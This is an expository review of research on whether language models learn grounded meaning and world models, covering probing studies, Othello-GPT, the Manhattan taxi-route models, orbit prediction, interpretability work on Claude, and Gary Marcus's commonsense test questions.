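In the 2020 discussion of the octopus argument, Bender accepted that a learner with some connection to things outside language could in principle learn a lot. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested how much GPT-2 and GPT-3 could learn this way. They wrote small grids of zeros containing a single 1 and labelled each with the 1's position, for example "northeast". After some examples of north and east, the model had to name south and west. They did the same with words such as "left" and "top", and with 367 colours written as amounts of red, green and blue.

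Many tables on the web list colour codes next to colour names, so a model might just be remembering the answers. To check for this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the labels, so that north was called east, and so on around the compass. This makes remembered answers wrong but preserves the relations between the words. In another version they scrambled the labels at random, which destroys the relations too. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on words that the examples had left out.

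| Words | Normal labels | Rotated labels | Scrambled labels | Guessing among the words in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated labels as with normal ones, which is hard to explain by memorisation. The scores were low, though, even with generous marking that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". The GPT-2 models, which have at most 1.5 billion weights against GPT-3's 175 billion, did no better than guessing on the spatial words and the directions.

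The experiment tested models trained only on text, but the examples in the prompt gave them the starting point that Bender had allowed. A sceptic can also point out that the "world" was made of typed digits, so GPT-3 had only connected one piece of text with another. The result supports the narrower claim that GPT-3 had already learned from text how the direction words relate to each other and needed only a few examples to use this knowledge.

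### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They used the base versions, trained only on text. They ran 39,585 place names through a model and recorded its internal activity at the end of each name. Then they fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the recorded activity. The weights *W* are those that minimise

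‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where *A* is the recorded activity, *Y* is the true coordinates, and the last term discourages large weights. Finally they tried the probe on names it had not seen.

For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the positions of places around the world and 86% for places in the United States, but only 36% for places within New York City. It also explained 84% of the variation in the death years of historical figures. Probes did better on larger models than on smaller ones.

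Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the model might store only which country a place is in, and that the probe might learn from its training examples where each country lies. So they refitted the probe, leaving out one country at a time. Their error measure, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.5 for a random one, rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the left-out countries. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. They take this as weak evidence that the model has learned positions in its own coordinates, and that the probe memorises how to convert these into latitude and longitude. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to random guessing.

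Simple word counts may explain where the map comes from. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) describes evidence that counting which words occur together is enough to recover some properties of geographical maps. Writers tend to mention neighbouring towns in the same passage, so the counts contain rough distances. This makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't show that the model has no map, since a surveyor also works out positions from distances. A more serious worry is that a probe can find information that the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that track place and time, and interfered with them to check that they affect what the model does.

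### Sounds, tastes and movements

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, sounds or tastes are, and compared the ratings with people's (*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, 2023). The models got only written descriptions and three examples of human ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a violin. The models also rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do.

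For consonants, the correlation between the ratings of two halves of the human participants was only 0.46, so GPT-4's 0.57 is about as good as one could expect. The high scores for loudness and colour are less impressive, because the descriptions contain numbers, namely decibels and the parts of a colour code, and a model can do well largely by comparing them. A model can also learn about octaves from any book on music theory. For taste and timbre, the description is little more than a name, such as "quinine" or "clarinet", and the scores are much lower.

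In a larger study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 ordinary words on 18 scales, using the same instructions that earlier studies had given to thousands of people. Seven scales, such as how exciting a word is, were not directly about the senses or the body. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how much they experience it with the torso. Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence of this gap.

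| Model | Trained on | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models did not match people on any scale to do with the senses or movement, although their ratings still correlated with people's, only more weakly. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) likewise found that larger models came closer to people's ratings, but every model remained further from people than people were from each other.

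Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images agreed better with people on scales related to vision, and also on touch. This does not establish that the images made the difference, because GPT-4 also had far more and better training of other kinds than GPT-3.5, and Gemini was trained on images too but did not match people on any sensory scale. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the earlier GPT models by about 0.15 for colour, but by about as much for pitch, taste and consonants, where pictures should not help. They attributed the improvement to better training on text.

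All these ratings come from models of about 2023, so the size of the gap may have changed. Measuring what text alone can do has also become harder, because developers now train most leading models on images as well.

### Matching pictures to words without captions

Bender and Koller's photograph test depends on whether anything could connect a model's knowledge of words with its knowledge of pictures. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed such a connection in 2024, calling it the platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that images, texts and sounds are partial views of the same reality, and that models trained on any of them represent that reality in increasingly similar ways as they grow. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things.

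The vectors in a vision model and those in a language model have no common scale, so one cannot compare them directly. One can compare neighbours, however. Researchers take *n* photographs with captions, show the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find the *k* nearest neighbours of each item within its own model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

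score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here *Aᵢ* is the set of photographs nearest to photograph *i*, and *Bᵢ* is the set of captions nearest to caption *i*. With ten neighbours and a thousand photographs, chance gives about 0.01. Neither model was trained on the captions, which are used only to calculate the score. Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was 0.16, and they left open whether that is high. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also found that separately trained vision and language models converge, and that the structure they share reflects fine distinctions in human judgments.

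If a language model and a vision model arrange concepts similarly enough, one might be able to match words to pictures without captions. Suppose a vision model has sorted photographs of cats, dogs and lorries into three unnamed groups. In both models, two of the three are close together and the third is far away, so the distant group must be the lorries. We can't yet tell which of the other groups is cats and which is dogs, but adding wolves would help, because wolves are closer to dogs. A computer can try to find the assignment of words to groups that makes the two sets of distances agree best. Dominik Schnaus and colleagues did this in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025). They found that the method worked for many sets of categories, and built an image classifier that did better than chance without ever seeing a labelled picture. They also had a technique for choosing sets that were likely to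 match, so their results do not show that the method works for categories in general.

This is the closest anyone has come to the photograph test, and it counts against Bender and Koller's reason for expecting failure. They held that text without signs of intent contains no information about which things words refer to. If a program can find the dogs among unlabelled photographs by comparing distances, text does contain some of that information. Counting how many of the dogs are jumping requires much more, so their prediction about the test itself still stands.

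The gap between text and vision is small if captions are allowed. Merullo et al. (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, trained a single linear map from the output of a vision model into a language model that had learned only from text, and left the language model unchanged. The combined system performed competitively on image tasks. The map is too simple to teach the language model much about pictures, so the model must already have learned most of the necessary concepts from text. But training the map takes examples that connect pictures and text, so the result doesn't show what a system without such examples could do.

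Critics of the platonic hypothesis doubt that the models are converging. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that when Huh and colleagues tried another common measure of similarity, the trend was very weak, even between models of the same kind. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argue that part of the apparent agreement arises because larger models have more possible chance correlations. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) repeated the comparison in November 2026 and found that the trend holds for newer models when the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model still agree much less than two models of the same kind do.

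The strongest objection is that the remaining gap may never close. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, and that larger models will not fix this because the cause lies in the data. This is plausible, since a caption such as "two dogs on a beach" fits countless photographs and leaves out most of what each one shows. They also found that systems with better-aligned vision and language parts make fewer mistakes on simple visual tasks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) is more favourable to the hypothesis. It compares models by their Jacobians, which describe how a network's output changes when its input changes slightly, and concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.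 The two results need not conflict, since they concern different properties of the models and an approximate match can still leave out a lot.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) suggests that part of the gap comes from how language models learn. It proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs link the same states of it. Predicting the next token satisfies these conditions poorly. A different kind of text model, with 109 million weights and trained on 116 billion tokens, had representations closer to those of vision models than language models 660 times its size did. So text seems to contain more information about the visible world than models easily learn by predicting the next token.

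### Structure and reference

People who credit language models with understanding can explain these results by saying that the relations between words mirror the relations between things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning lies largely in such relations. If so, a model that places violet next to purple and far from olive has part of the meaning of "violet", even if it has never seen anything violet. Defenders of this view can also cite people born blind, who in several studies judge colours much as sighted people do. But the comparison is imperfect, because blind people have other senses, unlike a model trained only on text.

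On the deflationary reading, the models have learned a structure without learning what it describes. If "left" and "right" were swapped throughout the language, their relations to each other and to "up" and "down" would stay the same, so a model that knows only these relations cannot tell which side is which. Patel and Pavlick's rotated labels and the misplaced countries in Gurnee and Tegmark's map are similar, because the model has the arrangement but something else has to fix its position. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the related disjunction problem. If an internal state is active for horses and also for cows seen in the dark, correlation cannot settle whether it represents horses or horses-or-dimly-seen-cows.

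The colour and map results do little to decide between these readings, because Bender and Koller had already allowed that a model can learn which words are similar. The results of matching without captions matter more, because they bear on reference. The method's partial success suggests that Søgaard's claim that only one way of matching words to things fits well holds in some cases.

The graded result in Xu and colleagues' study is a problem for the extreme versions of both views. It is hard to explain why GPT-3.5 matched people on more than half of the scales unrelated to the senses if text teaches nothing about the world, or why it matched them on none of the others if text alone is enough. More moderate people on both sides would have predicted the gradient, since people write a great deal about whether things are exciting and very little about how they move their torso when handling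 a flower.

### Pushing the table

A 2026 chatbot easily answers LeCun's question about the object on the table, but it is again not a pure language model. It could also have learned the answer from the transcript of his interview, which is on the web, so at least one text now explains what happens when someone pushes the table. A fair test would use a text-only base model trained before January 2022, such as the original GPT-3, and would vary the question to check whether the model had learned something more general than one sentence. For example, a book moves with a slowly pushed table, a ball may roll off, and a lamp that hangs from the ceiling just above the table stays where it is.

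The best evidence for LeCun's side comes from video. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) used a method from research on infants. It showed models possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured whether the models predicted the impossible ones less accurately. A model that had learned by predicting missing parts of videos passed many of these tests, while language models that can also take in video scored closer to chance. This supports LeCun's belief that machines can learn physics by watching. It is weaker evidence about what text can teach, because a language model can fail such a test by misreading the video even if it has learned from text that objects don't vanish.

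LeCun still holds his broader view that language alone will not produce human-level intelligence. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he argues that a small child has already taken in about as much raw information through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much useful information each source contains. He expects language models to do well at coding and mathematics. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he says he was surprised that simple prediction works so well for text, and that learning from video has proved much harder.

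He also told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. But if a model's output states that the object will move with the table, it has predicted the consequence he gave as an example in 2022.

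## Othello boards, city maps and planets: tests for world models

Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models, meaning internal representations of a situation that a system uses to produce its outputs. A person who predicts that a cup will move with the table under it has something similar, some picture of the cup and the table. According to the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, language models produce text without any model of the world. The opposite forecast is that a system must build one to predict text well enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it.

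A member of a research team at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a small example in a comment on the forum post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. When a user asks what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". For "An" to be more likely than "A", something in the model must already favour a word starting with a vowel.

Either forecast is hard to test on ordinary text, because nobody can list everything that is true in the situation a paragraph describes. Researchers therefore trained models on data from small worlds whose exact state they knew at every step.

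### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out who holds each square from a list of the squares played requires replaying the game.

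Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill (four start occupied), and it was given no information about which squares are neighbours, such as B4 and C4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a second copy trained on about 110,000 games between championship players, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves. It made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

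They then looked for the board with a probe, a small classifier that took the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs) and predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 25% on an untrained network, which matters because a flexible enough probe might work out the board by itself. Linear probes, the kind Gurnee and Tegmark used to find a map in Llama 2, can compute little on their own, and they misclassified at least 20% of squares even on the trained network.

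Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why earlier linear probes had done poorly. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When they labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, a linear probe classified 99.6% of them correctly. So when a probe fails, the model may still hold the information in a form the researchers did not think of.

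### Why the edit matters more than the probe

A successful probe can also mislead. The philosopher Cameron Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printing factory had available, but nobody uses that information to navigate. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the others, researchers have to change the state and see what happens.

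Li and colleagues did this by altering the activations until the probe reported a different board, with one disc black instead of white, for example. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Nanda and colleagues later did the same with a single addition at each layer:

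x′ = x + αp

Here *x* is the activation, *p* is the direction the linear probe found for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the push.

| Edit | Errors per position without the edit | Errors per position with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change one disc, ordinary boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change one disc, boards no legal game can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
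| Flip a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible boards are the strongest evidence. No game in the training data led to them, so the network cannot have memorized the next moves and must have calculated them from something that works like a board.

This result refutes the claim that a system trained only to predict sequences cannot have a world model. The training data was pure form in Bender and Koller's sense, and the network still recovered the state of the board. Sceptics can fairly reply that Othello is tiny and has exact rules, and that the move list contains everything needed to work out the board. Ordinary text, by contrast, leaves out most of what is true in the situation it describes.

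Othello-GPT also doesn't always rely on its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, and did so more often towards the end. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network seems to run both a shortcut and the board calculation in parallel. The basic result has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

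### Taxi directions without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed a stricter test. They wanted to know whether a model's outputs, taken together, are consistent with one world. Write *Lᵂ(q)* for the set of continuations that are legal from state *q*, and *Lᵐ(s)* for the set that the model allows after a sequence *s*. The model has recovered the world if

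Lᵂ(q) = Lᵐ(s)

for every state *q* and every sequence *s* that leads to it. They prove that a model meets this condition exactly when it is right about every possible next token after every legal sequence. In that sense, perfect prediction does force a system to behave as if it had the right model.

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without having a world model. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

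The realistic test case was Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N, NW, E". One model learned from the shortest routes and another from random walks. A third, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, performed much like the first. All three gave legal next turns almost 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

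Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes. The model should allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, and different continuations after routes that end at different places. They also replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns, as a road closure might require, and checked whether the model still completed a valid route. They ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello models.

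| Model | Same position, same continuations | Different positions told apart | Valid to the end, no detours | Valid to the end, 10% of moves replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

The scores in the first two columns of figures run from 0 to 1. The model trained on random Othello games passes every test, so the tests can be passed. The model trained on championship games also makes legal moves, and a probe can recover the board from it, but it fails almost as badly as the taxi model trained on shortest routes. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a small part of what the rules allow, and a model can predict that part well without learning the rest.

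Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model, using real streets wherever the routes permitted. The map had streets marked northwest that faced east, and flyovers above other streets. When they put random mistakes into correct routes at the model's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan, so the number of errors alone does not explain the distortions. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

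However, the random-walk model's score of 0.50 depends on a threshold. A continuation counted as allowed if the model gave each step a probability of at least 1%. In one check with a threshold of 0.01%, the score rose to 0.79, and the model still told nearly all different positions apart.

### Inside the taxi model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model and found a good map. Their probe identified the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the taxi's encoded position in 200 test scenes. The model then chose the turn that was right for the new position 93% of the time, against 0% without an edit and 8% when they substituted a random intersection. Streets were a little less reliable, with a probe naming the next intersection after a given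 turn correctly about 89% of the time.

The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a set of directions in its activations that encodes which way the destination lies. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

They attribute the bad routes to interference. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space where 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation, so the directions for different intersections overlap. The signal for the true position is usually strong enough to overcome this, but on routes unlike the training data, far from the goal after many turns, it weakens, and another intersection can become more active. The model then chooses a turn that is legal at that other intersection. The turn is often legal at the true one too, because intersections with the same legal turns lie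 close together in the space.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of long rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for treating equal positions alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. In the hardest detour test, which forced the model's least likely legal turn three times out of four, success rose from 63% to 72%. Interference therefore accounts for some of the failures, but many remain after the repair.

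Grzankowski and colleagues had allowed for a case like this. They distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well that ability shows on a given occasion, and they list interference inside the network as one reason performance might fall short of competence. Defenders can abuse this distinction, since almost any failure can be blamed on performance. Here, though, separate evidence supports the competence, and a repair that targets the suspected cause improves the performance.

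Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still holds for the other taxi models. In the one trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and the model completed none of the hardest detours. So a model can find the shortest route across Manhattan 97% of the time with a poor map of it. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a system must build a good world model if it predicts well enough, unless "well enough" includes unusual routes.

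### Planets without gravity

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The law also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on orbits would make the same step from Kepler's laws to Newton's.

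Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Then they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. A few examples should have been enough if the network had been using Newton's law or something equivalent, but its force predictions were poor.

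With a larger set of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions of the strength of the force. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

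The network may have failed because a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass when the sun is far heavier, so it could hardly have learned a quantity that the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true force values from every test orbit, which in principle determine the masses, and by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The repeated experiment gave another wrong law, though in this one the force at least weakened with distance.

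They also applied a more general test to Othello, training networks on small sets of invented labels that depended only on the board and checking whether the networks gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) scored 0.70 after learning to play and 0.71 with no training on the game. When they had a network draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but that board usually had the right legal moves. This suggests that networks learn as much of the state as their training task requires and may not carry the rest over to a new task. Beckmann and colleagues point out that a network can group states by their legal moves and also have a faithful map, as the taxi model does.

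In a small extra test, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of their guesses for the other positions were poor. All three could certainly have recited Newton's law, but they did not apply it. The test covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

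Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic reason for the failure on orbits. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. It never fully learned which bins were close together, so it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

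Liu and colleagues therefore fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only the last two. With two positions, a probe recovered the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With a hundred, it recovered the shape better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The first network had learned something like Newton's physics and the second something like Kepler's geometry. The researchers probed the networks but did not edit them, so how each one uses this information is less certain than in Othello.

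The network with the long memory made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. The shallower theory therefore predicted better. An ellipse is still a correct model of an orbit, but many people expected prediction to lead these systems to the deepest explanation, and at least here it did not.

### Steps inside Claude

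These were all small networks that learned one task. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers used attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another as the model produces an answer. The method works on a simplified copy of the network, and the researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

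One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed an intermediate step, in which features for "Texas" became active and then combined with features for naming a capital, rather than a single learned association between those words and "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a similar edit. After the researchers replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little".

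In the other well-known case, the researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyme, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, they had expected it to choose word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. Instead, features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". This is better evidence than most, because the researchers had expected the opposite and suppressing "rabbit" changed the whole line to suit the new ending.

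These results refute a strict reading of the claim that a language model only strings words together from left to right. But the researchers changed one link in one chain, so the results don't show that Claude has one coherent picture of American geography. A sceptic can also say that "Texas" here stands for a pattern in text, not the place. Yetman thinks representations partly drive language models' behaviour, but takes no position on whether they represent the world or only features of text.

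### What would still divide the two sides

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz went further than Yetman in a 2025 paper on mechanistic indicators of understanding, which uses findings of this kind to describe three levels. A model reaches the first level when it has a concept, which links the many ways a thing can appear in text. It reaches the second when it connects facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It reaches the third when it replaces a store of separate facts with a general procedure that produces them. They stress that models often run several mechanisms in parallel for the same job, some general and some crude, so a model can reach a level in one mechanism but not in another.

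This makes the evidence usable, but it is also a choice of definition. A deflationist can accept all these findings and still refuse to call any of the three levels understanding. The experiments do settle the narrower question of whether models use internal representations of situations, and some models do. The quality of these representations depends heavily on the training data, and good ones often exist alongside shortcuts.

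The two sides still expect different things about how widely a model uses such a representation. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a parcel is in the green van. Researchers find the internal state that encodes the parcel's location and edit it to encode the red van instead. Then they ask the chatbot where the parcel is, whether it will reach Leeds if only the green van goes there, and whether it is safe to scrap the red van. If the model uses one representation for everything, the edit should change all the answers consistently. If it has a collection of separate tricks, the edit should change the answers to questions like those the researchers used to find the state, and few others. Both sides could write down in advance what share of the answers they expect to change.

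So far there are hints in both directions. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model, which suggests that larger models rely more on shared representations. But Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Michael Lepori and others, who found that language models can build a representation from the text they are given and then fail to use it when a task requires it.

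## Gary Marcus's test questions and the argument over scale

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that language models have no proper model of the world and that more data and bigger networks will not give them one. His evidence is mostly simple questions that almost any adult could answer but the language models of the time got wrong. Each time a stronger model came out, somebody tried his old questions on it, and the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the results.

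### Trophies and cookies

Marcus published his first well-known set of test questions in January 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient. He typed the beginning of a passage and let GPT-2 continue it. When the passage described two trophies on a table and then another being added, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave 24 cookies. It correctly had a person from Athens speaking Greek, but it had a person from Mykonos speaking Creole and one from Hamburg speaking English. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark that Marcus had presented a month earlier.

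Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of an old philosophical dispute. John Locke thought people learn nearly everything from experience. Nativists, including Noam Chomsky and Marcus himself, think people are born with ways of representing things like objects, space, time and causes. GPT-2 had almost nothing built in and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, and Marcus concluded that Locke's hypothesis had so far failed.

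Marcus blames the learning system, whereas Bender and Koller hold that text does not contain meaning. He calls it absurd to excuse GPT-2 because it had only text, since people understand written stories without pictures all the time. He does not discuss the fact that those people have usually seen a good deal of the world before they read the story. A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed a hybrid system that would combine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning, organised around cognitive models. If he is right, a much larger network with nothing more built in should keep failing in the same ways.

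### GPT-3 and the grape juice

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked for access and did not get it, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their questions for them. That August they published six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In the most famous one, someone with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

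They granted that rewording a question often produced the right answer. For example, GPT-3 chose "safe" when they presented the grape juice as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. But they thought such successes were no reason to trust the system, because a user can't know in advance which wording will work. They wrote that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

They also put their full test log online, as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 answers they called flawed. They rightly describe these totals as "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones it answered sensibly without recording how many. So nobody can work out from the log how often GPT-3 failed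 on ordinary questions.

The log is still informative about individual questions, because Summers-Stay ran most of them twice, once with GPT-3 always giving its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. One question concerned a dining table too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's first answer was to saw the door in half, and its second was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Another question concerned a person who stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The first answer was acceptable, but the second changed the subject to the Cremation Association of North America. The article printed the failure in both cases. These failures are good evidence for its claim that GPT-3 was unreliable, but weaker evidence that GPT-3 had no grasp of tables or cigarettes at all.

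Some of the other results are worse for GPT-3 than the totals suggest. When bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant was added to the cranberry juice, GPT-3's most probable continuation put the drinker in hospital, and Marcus and Davis counted all three answers as successes. But a system that predicted harm whenever somebody absent-mindedly poured something into a drink would give the same three answers, as well as GPT-3's wrong answer about grape juice.

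### Alexander's retest

In June 2022 the writer Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on many of the published questions and reported the results in the Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*.

| Question | Earlier answer | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more. How many? | Five (GPT-2) | Three |
| Four plates with a cookie on each. How many cookies? | 24 (GPT-2) | Four |
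| Grape juice gets into the cranberry juice. What happens to the drinker? | Dies (GPT-3, 2020) | Takes a sip to check the taste |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" (GPT-3, 2020) | At the dry cleaner's |

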